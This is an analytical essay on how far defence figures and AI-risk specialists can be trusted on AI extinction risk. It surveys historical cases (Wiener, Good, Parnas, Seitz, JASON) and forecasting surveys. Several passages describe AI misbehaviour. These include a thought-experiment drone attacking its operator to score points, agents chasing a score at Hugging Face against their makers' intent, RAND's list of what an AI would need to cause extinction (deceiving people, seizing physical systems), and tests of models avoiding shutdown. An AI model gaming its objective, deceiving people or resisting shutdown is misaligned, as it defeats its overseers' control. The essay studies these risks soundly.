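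News outlets around the world repeated the story. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. He added that nobody would need to run a simulation to see that the outcome was plausible.

Hamilton's job made the story more misleading. A colonel who tests AI is one of the few people who could have witnessed such a thing, so readers took it for an observation. As a thought experiment, it illustrates how a badly chosen score can reward behaviour the designers would hate. The argument would have been just as good coming from a student, because Hamilton's position would have added weight only if he had been reporting a result.

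A similar confusion spread in 2026, when social media posts claimed that an AI model had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow explained that the posts had misread a senator's remarks about the real exercise in which the agency tested its own networks.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved a little like the drone in Hamilton's story, because they also pursued a score in a way their makers did not want. The later incident makes the general idea more believable, but it does not make the drone story evidence. Anyone who hears a similar story should ask who ran the test and whether there is a record of it.

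### Testing the steps to extinction

Specialists can study what human extinction would take, even though nobody can have observed it. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research institute with a long history in nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate heating of the planet.

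Defence analysts have spent decades studying questions about nuclear war, such as how many warheads exist, where they would fall, and how far smoke from burning cities would cool the earth and ruin harvests. The RAND researchers thought that even a war using all the world's warheads would be unlikely to kill everyone. A nuclear strategist who knows nothing about language models can use such findings to set an upper limit on the risk that AI causes extinction through nuclear war, however likely AI is to start one.

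The same finding is far less reassuring about catastrophes short of extinction. A warning about a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity would not be exaggerated, even though the species would survive. Defence figures who say that AI will not "wipe out humanity" may be right that some people would survive, but their claim does not address most of the danger.

Disease is also less certain to kill everyone than people often assume. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, some of them in remote places. An AI system trying to cause human extinction would have to kill those survivors by other means. The RAND researchers judged this extremely difficult but could not rule it out. They also took seriously the risk that an AI system could heat the planet, because some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide and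 last for centuries. Enough of these gases could make the planet uninhabitable, but producing that much would require industry on a scale that would be hard to hide.

The study also lists what an AI system would need to do to cause extinction: have extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that could bring it about, win people's help or deceive them, and keep running without human maintenance. Defence specialists can say a good deal about how weapons connect to computer networks and how long machinery runs without spare parts, but much less about how a trained system might come to have extinction as a goal.

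Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a superhuman system could find a method nobody has thought of. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess master without predicting the master's moves, and listing three routes does not rule out a fourth. The objection has force, but a chess player starts with the pieces already in place, while an AI system would need materials, energy, factories and time, and people might notice it gathering these resources. A logistics officer may know as much as an AI developer about how far intelligence can make up for a shortage of them.

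## Earlier cases of defence scientists judging a wider danger

Since the Second World War, scientists who had worked on guns, codes and military software have made claims about wider dangers. Some of those claims are old enough to compare with what happened next, which is not yet possible for what defence figures said in 2026 about AI and extinction.

### Norbert Wiener and the purpose in the machine

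During the Second World War Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes many seconds to reach its target, so the gunner has to aim where the aircraft will be. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow designed a device to predict that position from the aircraft's recent path. The armed forces never used it, but the work got Wiener thinking about feedback, in which a person or machine uses the results of one action to correct the next.

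Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputed the common belief that a machine can do only what its makers put into it and so must stay under their control. His evidence was a checkers (draughts) program developed at IBM. It scored possible moves by features such as the number of pieces gained, and it changed the weight of each feature according to which past games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer.

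Wiener added that a fast machine may finish its task before anybody understands what it is doing. People might be able to switch it off but not know when they should. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. He wrote that anyone who starts such a machine should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

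His military example was a machine that learns when to launch nuclear missiles. Enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game left out something the country cared about, the machine might sacrifice the country to win on points. Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone was a smaller version of the same idea 63 years later.

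Wiener's war work plainly helped him here, because prediction, feedback and delay are all in the argument. It was not enough, though. Anti-aircraft guns did not learn, and he needed the checkers program to show that a machine could surprise its own maker. He was also careful about where his knowledge stopped. Friends who worked on chess programs expected them to reach master level in 10 to 25 years, but Wiener said he was no chess expert and would not make a forecast of his own. (His friends did quite well. A machine called Belle earned a master's rating in 1983.)

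Engineers have since seen many cases of the mismatch Wiener described, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Wiener did not say how often such mismatches would happen or whether one would be fatal to humanity, and the incidents so far do not settle either question.

### I. J. Good changes his mind

The statistician Irving John Good spent much of the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, as chief statistician to Alan Turing. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* describes how the codebreakers used probability and early computing machines to rule out settings of the German Enigma cipher machine. Good had therefore seen machines help with an intellectual task on which thousands of lives depended.

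In 1965 I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. James Barrat points out that people often leave out that condition.

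Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument needs another assumption. Suppose the first redesign improves the machine by an amount *g*, and each later redesign adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is less than 1, all the improvements together come to

*g* + *gr* + *gr*² + … = *g* / (1 − *r*).

Suppose a machine gains *g* from its first redesign of itself, and each later redesign gains it *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is one half, the total gain never exceeds 2*g*, however often the machine redesigns itself. If *r* is 1 or more, the total gain has no limit. Nobody could learn the value of *r* from breaking codes, and no experiment in 1965 could have measured it.

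Barrat suspects that the war inspired the essay. But Good said in a 1996 interview that he wrote it after studying artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells. In 1960 IBM had asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early network that learned to recognise simple patterns. If Good's career makes his argument more credible, the reason is probably his study of neural networks rather than his codebreaking.

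Good's forecasts have a mixed record. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading models are enormous neural networks. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, but nobody did. His central argument is still open. AI systems now do a growing share of the research that improves AI, as he expected, but we can't tell from that alone whether the gains will keep compounding.

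Good's 1965 paper opens by saying that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1998 he wrote a short autobiography for an award ceremony, which nobody read aloud and which Barrat found among Good's papers. In it Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing the machines from taking over. He can therefore be quoted in support of either hope or despair, with the same wartime record behind both. He changed his verdict because of a view about how countries compete, a subject on which a statistician has no special authority.

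### David Parnas and the missile shield

In 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars, was supposed to detect a Soviet attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at the warheads in flight. Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that the SDI office had recruited nine scientists to advise on the computing at $1,000 a day. One of them, David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned in June 1985.

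Parnas did not oppose defence work. He had studied software engineering for more than 20 years, including more than eight working on software for military aircraft. In 1977 two Navy research centres asked him to prove the value of academic methods by rebuilding one of the Navy's programs. The project was meant to take two to four years but was still unfinished after eight.

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. A little more weight on a bridge bends it a little more, so engineers can test a few loads and calculate the rest. But a tiny change in a program's input can send it down a completely different path. A program that depends on *n* separate yes-or-no conditions can face 2ⁿ combinations of them, and for 300 conditions that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to test. Programmers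 instead make software reliable by letting people use it and fixing what goes wrong. Parnas mentioned programmers who flew by helicopter to Navy ships to fix software, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

With a missile shield, the enemy would choose the decoys and could change them on the day of an attack, nobody could rehearse a full nuclear attack, and the war would be over before anyone could fix a fault. Parnas concluded that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the system. This claim is more modest than saying the system would fail, and easier to defend, because he did not have to predict what the software would do.

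Supporters of SDI answered that the critics lacked the relevant expertise. The computer files of John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford University's AI laboratory, include an unpublished draft called *Computing for SDI* (1985). It accuses the critics of helping a political cause by "speaking beyond their competence", which Ballantyne would later call epistemic trespassing. According to the draft, no principle of computer science limits how large a reliable program can be. The telephone company AT&T had switched on a program of about ten million instructions, and it worked although nobody had tested it from end to end.

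The telephone example is a fair reply to the claim that big programs never work first time. But no enemy was trying to confuse AT&T's program, and engineers could repair it the next morning. Parnas had more experience relevant to that difference than most of the people who called him incompetent. The draft's argument that even an imperfect shield might deter an attack was better. It depends on how an adversary would react, which is a question of strategy that Parnas's work on aircraft software could not answer.

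Lin (1985), in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, argued separately from Parnas that reliable software for such a defence might be impossible. In *Speaking as scientists*, Rebecca Slayton, who studies how scientists influence defence policy, compares the computing professionals in this dispute with the physicists. She finds that physicists discussed missile defence as a set of fairly simple systems under natural laws, which let them reach some agreement. Computing professionals talked about complex systems and how people produce them, and they stayed divided between theory and practice. Cimbala (2014), in a review of Slayton's book *Arguments that Count*, notes that neither profession was ever unanimous.

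A physicist could calculate whether a beam had enough energy to burn through a missile, and an opponent could check the calculation. Parnas had to rely on decades of experience with software failures, and an outsider could hardly tell whether his judgement was sound or too pessimistic. Most arguments about losing control of AI are like his. No agreed law lets anyone calculate the answer, so listeners depend more on whether they trust the person making the argument.

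Politics made the scientists' credibility harder to judge. Many scientists boycotted SDI research money, and Slayton's *Discursive Choices* examines how they moved between scientific and political arguments in doing so. Parnas said he was leaving politics aside. He had also given up a well-paid position, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right.

Later experience supports his account of software. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, Slayton describes how the Patriot system failed in the 1991 Gulf War, 12 years before the shootings that Hawley studied. Patriot had hit six targets in tests, but in the war it missed at least 28 times in 29 attempts, by the count she cites, largely because Iraqi missiles broke up and corkscrewed as they fell. Its designers had also expected crews to run it for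 only a few hours at a time. When crews left it on for days, a small timing error grew until Patriot missed a missile that killed 28 Americans in their barracks, the day before the corrected software arrived.

Patriot later improved. The Army credited a newer version with stopping nine out of nine missiles in the 2003 war, although Slayton warns that a new kind of target could undo such a record. Parnas would have expected improvement after years of use and repair. But Patriot defends a small area, and nobody ever built Reagan's shield, so Parnas's main claim has not been tested directly. A more limited American system against long-range missiles had hit 8 of 16 test targets by the time Slayton wrote.

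Parnas's side remarks have a more mixed record. He was right that "expert systems", programs built from specialists' rules of thumb, would not lead far. He also said that AI resembles intelligence only as artificial flowers resemble real ones, and he doubted that automatic programming would change much, but language models now write programs from plain English descriptions. He had never seen anyone prove the correctness of a program as long as 500 lines. In 2009 researchers finished such a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines, and AI models can now write proofs of this sort too.

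One of Parnas's objections to proofs still holds. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but nobody can write a reliable specification of what an enemy will do. Parnas seems to have been much better at explaining why a job was hard than at predicting which tools other researchers would invent.

### Frederick Seitz and borrowed standing

The draft in McCarthy's files contains a suggestion from "Jastrow", presumably the astrophysicist Robert Jastrow. In 1984 Jastrow had founded the George C. Marshall Institute with the physicists William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz to defend SDI. Seitz, an important solid-state physicist, had worked on weapons research during the Second World War, advised NATO and served as president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

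From the late 1970s Seitz also helped the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds distribute about $45 million for medical research. Much of the research was respectable and had little to do with smoking. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that it was valuable to the company because it brought friendly scientists and a reputation for open inquiry. In the 1990s Seitz disputed the evidence that secondhand smoke is dangerous. In a 1996 *Wall Street Journal* article, he accused scientists of corrupting a United Nations climate report by changing a chapter after its review. Benjamin Santer, the chapter's lead author, replied that he had made the changes in response to reviewers, as the rules required.

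Two years later Seitz wrote a letter to accompany a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. The letter went out with an article formatted like a paper in the Academy's journal. The Academy announced that it had nothing to do with the petition.

Seitz was wrong on both subjects. Second-hand smoke causes lung cancer and heart disease, and human activity is warming the planet. Being a physicist does not fully explain his errors, since physics is part of climate science and a physicist can learn the rest. But Seitz had no research record in epidemiology or climate, and a large body of published evidence on both subjects already pointed the other way. He would have needed to show what was wrong with that evidence. His former presidency was no substitute for doing so, though it could easily make a newspaper reader think that someone had. Parnas also disagreed with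 many powerful people, but he gave reasons that other programmers could examine.

### Two reports from 2017

JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, gave the Pentagon a reassuring judgement on AI. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) says that, to most computer scientists, claims of an existential threat from AI "seem at best uninformed". Those claims came from people like the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had warned that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

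The panel's judgement drew little on military experience. The panel looked only at unclassified basic research, received no briefings on the Pentagon's own development programmes, and heard mostly from academics. In Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists said that officials used JASON's reports as a "reality check" but did not have to follow them. The Pentagon commissioned the report but did not make the judgement in it, so the Pentagon's involvement was no reason to give that judgement extra weight.

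JASON's reasoning depends on distinguishing ordinary AI, which does particular tasks, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task that a person can. It argued that the warnings all came from predictions about AGI, a small research area that had achieved little. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was transforming the rest of AI but "may impact AGI only modestly". As evidence, the panel cited chess and Go, which people had once thought a machine could win only with something like human understanding. Deep Blue won at chess through fast search, and AlphaGo won at Go by adding neural networks to search, both without a breakthrough in general thinking.

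JASON thought the same was true of weapons. A drone that acts "autonomously" follows complicated rules without choosing its own goals, so it is "not even a small step" towards AGI. The panel also quoted a group of prominent AI researchers who had found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat and did not expect machines with their own long-term goals in the near future.

Some of this was sound in 2017. Even the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigned on AI risk, told Motherboard he agreed that an existential threat was unlikely in the near term. But JASON inferred that the concern was "uninformed" because the danger was not near, and many of the people it was answering had never said that it was. JASON cited no survey of what most computer scientists believed. It also reported that AI research was so divided that an expert in computer vision might know rather little about language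 processing. If so, most computer scientists were not experts on AGI, and their impatience with the subject was weak evidence about it.

The panel's main technical expectation has turned out wrong. The general-purpose models of late 2026 came out of deep learning, which the panel expected to matter only modestly. They write software, discuss photographs and carry out long tasks in which they choose their own steps. People still disagree about whether any of them counts as AGI, and JASON might reply that they have no independent intent, since their goals come from training and instructions. Even so, the claim that there are "no present signs" of a revolution in general AI no longer holds.

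JASON partly anticipated this. Its report includes a picture of a street scene with an accordion player, and says that no machine of the time could discuss whether a passer-by would put money in the player's tip bag. JASON added that deep learning might be able to do so with enough data on human behaviour, and that there is no clear line between such abilities and general intelligence. An ordinary chatbot can now discuss the tip bag. Headlines repeated the report's confident sentence about existential threats but left out this qualification, which comes a few pages later.

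The panel did much better on reliability. It warned that neural networks fail in ways people have little intuition for, and that engineers did not know how to verify them. A Federation of American Scientists summary quoted its view that this could be a roadblock to using AI in lethal systems. The false report about the Chinese ship is consistent with the panel's warning.

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan of Harvard's Belfer Center wrote the other report, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, for the research agency of the US intelligence services. They mostly discussed weapons, spying and hacking, but The Washington Times (2017) quotes them as saying that "speculative but plausible hypotheses" suggest general AI, and especially superintelligence, could threaten humanity's existence.

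Nine years on, Allen and Chan look wiser than JASON. They deserve some credit for leaving open a possibility that a more distinguished panel dismissed, but their claim was much safer. "Speculative but plausible" would have looked equally reasonable whether AI advanced quickly or stalled. JASON made a claim about deep learning that was definite enough for us to tell it was wrong. Its mistake is also weaker evidence about extinction than it may seem. AI became general sooner than the panel expected, which removes one reason for dismissing the danger but doesn't show how large the danger is.

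Opinion in national-security circles has changed a lot since then. In March 2025 Mitre, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million excellent programmers. The survey in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* covered people from former under secretaries to retired generals and admirals, and the median respondent was 90 per cent confident that AGI would arrive by 2040. These people have seen recent models that JASON had not. But much of that evidence is public, so their change of mind does not give everyone else an independent reason to change theirs.

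### What the cases allow

Wiener's and Parnas's claims have held up best, and each carried over a specific mechanism from his defence work. Wiener explained how a machine can follow its instructions and still defeat their purpose, and he could point to an existing checkers program. Parnas explained why nobody can trust complicated software that has never been used in real conditions, and he could point to decades of faulty software. Other people could follow the reasoning without taking either man's word for it.

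Most of the poorer judgements were of two kinds. Good's date for ultraintelligence, Parnas's doubts about automatic programming and JASON's expectations of deep learning were forecasts of what researchers would or wouldn't manage to invent. Parnas and Good judged poorly even though they knew computing as well as almost anyone. Seitz made the other kind of mistake by setting aside evidence that other fields had already gathered.

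This distinction is easier to draw now than it was at the time, but some of it was visible then. A reader in 1985 could have seen that Parnas gave reasons for his claims about missile defence but little more than an opinion about the future of AI, and a reader in 2017 could have found JASON's own doubts in its report.

Counting how many of these people were right would be misleading. Most of them made several claims, of which some succeeded, some failed and some are still open, so the count would depend on how one divided up the claims. The bigger problem is that these cases are famous because of how they turned out. People remember Wiener because his warning came to look prophetic, and Seitz because he was so badly wrong. Other weapons scientists made predictions about computers that hardly anyone remembers, so the famous cases are not a representative sample.

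Suppose defence scientists had made 1,000 claims about wider dangers and only 100 were right. If historians remembered 60 per cent of the correct claims and 2 per cent of the others, they would remember 60 successes and 18 failures. The scientists would seem to have been right 77 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 10 per cent. If historians preferred to collect scandals, the scientists would seem to have been right less often than they were. To find the real rate, someone would have to list the claims before knowing how they turned out. Tetlock did this with political experts, but nobody has done it for defence scientists.

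## Whether specialists in AI risk judge it better

For a listener who discounts a general's opinion about extinction, the obvious alternative is the opinion of people who study AI risk for a living. They also matter to the argument from a credential, whose last premise is that no better-placed judge disagrees. Their job titles don't show that they are better judges, any more than Shanahan's or Luckey's do, but there is some evidence about what they know and how well they forecast.

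### What AI researchers know about AI risk

People who build AI do not necessarily know the research on its dangers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. Of the respondents, 63 per cent said they had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58 per cent for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33 per cent for the alignment problem.

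This matters less than it seems to, because people can understand an idea without knowing the specialist term for it. In the same survey, 43 per cent knew at most the name of "empirical risk minimisation", a textbook term for fitting a model by reducing its average error on data, though many of them presumably do this at work. And 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is the idea behind instrumental convergence, so some respondents must have accepted the idea without knowing the term well.

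Respondents' opinions differed by job. Field asked them how far they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. Safety researchers also rejected the idea that "we can always just turn off our AIs", averaging 1.29, while the other two groups averaged just below the middle of the scale. Even so, 77 per cent of all respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

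Safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample. There were probably seven of them, because their nine average ratings are all multiples of one seventh. Most came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey. With so few people, mostly from one programme, the survey provides little evidence about safety researchers in general.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. Knowing the concepts may also result from concern instead of causing it, since people who are frightened of AI are more likely to read about alignment than people who think the fear is silly. Similarly, theology students know more scripture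 than engineers do and are more likely to believe in God, but that correlation need not persuade an atheist that God exists.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One passage was on alignment, by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Participants' opinions hardly changed after the reading. This is slight evidence against the view that sceptics haven't heard the arguments, but five minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people got that far.

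### Superforecasters against specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had very good records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. From June to October they made forecasts, explained them to teammates and revised them. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations.

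The groups disagreed most about AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 2.13 and 12 per cent. Only about 30 of the experts were AI specialists, so a different 30 could easily have given different medians.

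Four months of discussion barely changed participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think people looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they would not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

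Part of the gap might have come from different views about how soon powerful AI would arrive, so after the tournament the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' median was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement was about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them.

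Experts on nuclear weapons and disease also made forecasts about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Knowledge of neural networks can't explain why someone is more worried about nuclear weapons. A general outlook might, such as a belief that governments handle dangerous technology badly. That belief could be right, but it is not a technical finding about AI, and a strategist or a general may be at least as well placed to judge it.

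The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42 per cent of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters, according to a passage from the full study quoted in the discussion below the announcement. A commenter there put the dropout rate at 51 per cent for experts and 19 per cent for superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been the ones who already took such dangers most seriously. This gives some support to Sankar's complaint about effective altruism, since the movement supplied many of the "experts" behind a much-quoted estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

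The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When the organisers asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 between efforts to avoid such dangers, both gave AI the largest share.

### The first 38 answers

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be checked by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, that nothing will change and that current trends will continue. Tetlock had found something similar with political experts.

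Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to the outcomes on three tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
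| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The AI experts did better on every row, which is the best evidence in the tournament that specialised knowledge helped. But they may have done better because specialists usually expect their own technology to advance quickly, and AI did. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, and there the optimism made their forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. Four questions are too few to tell whether the AI experts had real insight or were just optimistic.

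The scores were little help in choosing between a 3 per cent and a 0.38 per cent risk of extinction. Good and bad short-run forecasters were equally worried about the long run. This isn't surprising, because a few dozen questions are a weak test of skill with very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 38 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. That result had a 68 per cent chance if the forecaster was right and a 96 per cent chance if the true risk of each disaster was 0.1 per cent, so it is only weak evidence that the forecaster was too gloomy.

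One-year forecasts about AI may now be better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was close to the result on most of the tests it covered. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, on which forecasters guessed 20 percentage points too low. Some seem to have ignored the existing trend because they expected the test to be hard.

### The panels of 2026

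Since June 2025 the same institute has repeatedly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, company staff, policy researchers and economists, together with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts take some care over their answers, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Many of the same people answer the same question more than once, so the organisers can see who changes their mind.

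In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters again rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap halved, mainly because the superforecasters moved towards the experts, which is modest evidence that the experts had seen something before the superforecasters did.

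Even the specialists may have underestimated how fast AI is improving. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Experts can think AI is important without thinking it is deadly. In the same survey, 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to be good for the United States overall during the next 20 years. A later round, described in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, included the possibility of a ten-year jump in life expectancy.

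In May and June the institute asked the panel about catastrophe, which it defined, as the tournament had, as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 per cent if by then it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Much therefore depends on how capable AI becomes, and specialists have at least a small record of forecasting AI progress better than others. But a fivefold increase in a small risk still leaves a fairly small risk, and nobody has a record of estimating how small the risk was to begin with.

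People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. This question is broader than extinction, since humanity could lose control of its future without anyone dying. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10 per cent.

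A commenter on the survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas, given them memos arguing for some of those ideas, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. The organisers replied that many attendees had formed their views beforehand, but accepted that the event attracted people who were already worried. Polls of AI risk specialists in general have this problem, because someone who concludes that AI is harmless is unlikely to spend ten years trying to prevent it from killing people. Such polls will always lean towards alarm, just as a poll of weapons makers would lean towards the view that weapons are beneficial.

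National-security professionals hold views fairly close to those of the safety specialists. In a September 2026 survey reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, their median best guess for when AGI would arrive was 2032. The safety leaders said 2033 and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts said 2050, although each survey had its own definition or wording. A third of the national-security respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain that control. Two in five gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an AI catastrophe that kills ten million people. Luckey and Sankar therefore represent the wider security world poorly, and a reporter who contrasts "the military view" with "the AI safety view" may be contrasting a few individuals.

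Ten million people are about one in 800 of the world's population, a far lower threshold than one in ten. The definition of catastrophe matters even more in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which polled 272 experts. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at only 1 per cent, even with rapid AI progress. The two panels can hardly have meant the same thing by a catastrophe, so a listener learns very little from "experts say 10 per cent" without knowing what the experts were asked.

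### Is there any expertise to have?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is credible. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes. An astronomer can calculate whether a large asteroid will hit the earth, even though none that large has hit it in recorded history, because the laws of motion are well tested. For extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for trusting such judgement are not met.

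Humanity's survival to 2101 would hardly show which group had judged the danger better, because both expected it. The superforecasters' median implied a 99.62 per cent chance of avoiding extinction by AI, and the AI experts' median implied 97 per cent. Extinction would favour the experts more clearly, but no one would be left to compare the forecasts.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, neither Hubinger's claim that the risk exceeds 10 per cent nor Luckey's claim that it is nearly zero has a sound basis. A government that accepts their argument would still have to decide how careful to be, without a number it can trust. It might look for measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates, as the tournament's participants seem to have done when they agreed about the extra $10,000.

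The best reply is that, although nobody can observe extinction, researchers can now test parts of the question on real systems. They can look for unintended aims in models and check whether a monitoring program catches misbehaviour. About a third of Field's respondents agreed that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Researchers can test much of that claim by giving a model a chance to avoid shutdown and seeing what it does. The Hugging Face break-in was a less controlled test of how agents behave.

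People who run such tests get answers within days or weeks, and their colleagues can see when they are wrong. People in other fields acquire expertise through this kind of feedback, and it makes these specialists better judges of how models come to misbehave than any general, founder or philosopher who hasn't done the work. But it doesn't give them a probability of extinction, because they have to reason from models that people can still correct to models that people might not be able to correct. Those future models are more like the ones they test than like a drone's vision program, but nobody knows whether they are similar enough for the expertise to transfer.

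Another way to make progress is to ask the two sides what would change their minds. In a follow-up to the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift one side's view or the other's. A specialist who names such a question in advance risks the answer counting against them, and most commentators, military or civilian, avoid that risk.

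### One specialist's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than almost anyone, and did much to persuade others to take it seriously. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, examined whether people should therefore trust Yudkowsky's estimates more than those of other specialists. Yudkowsky was then writing as though AI was virtually certain to kill everyone.

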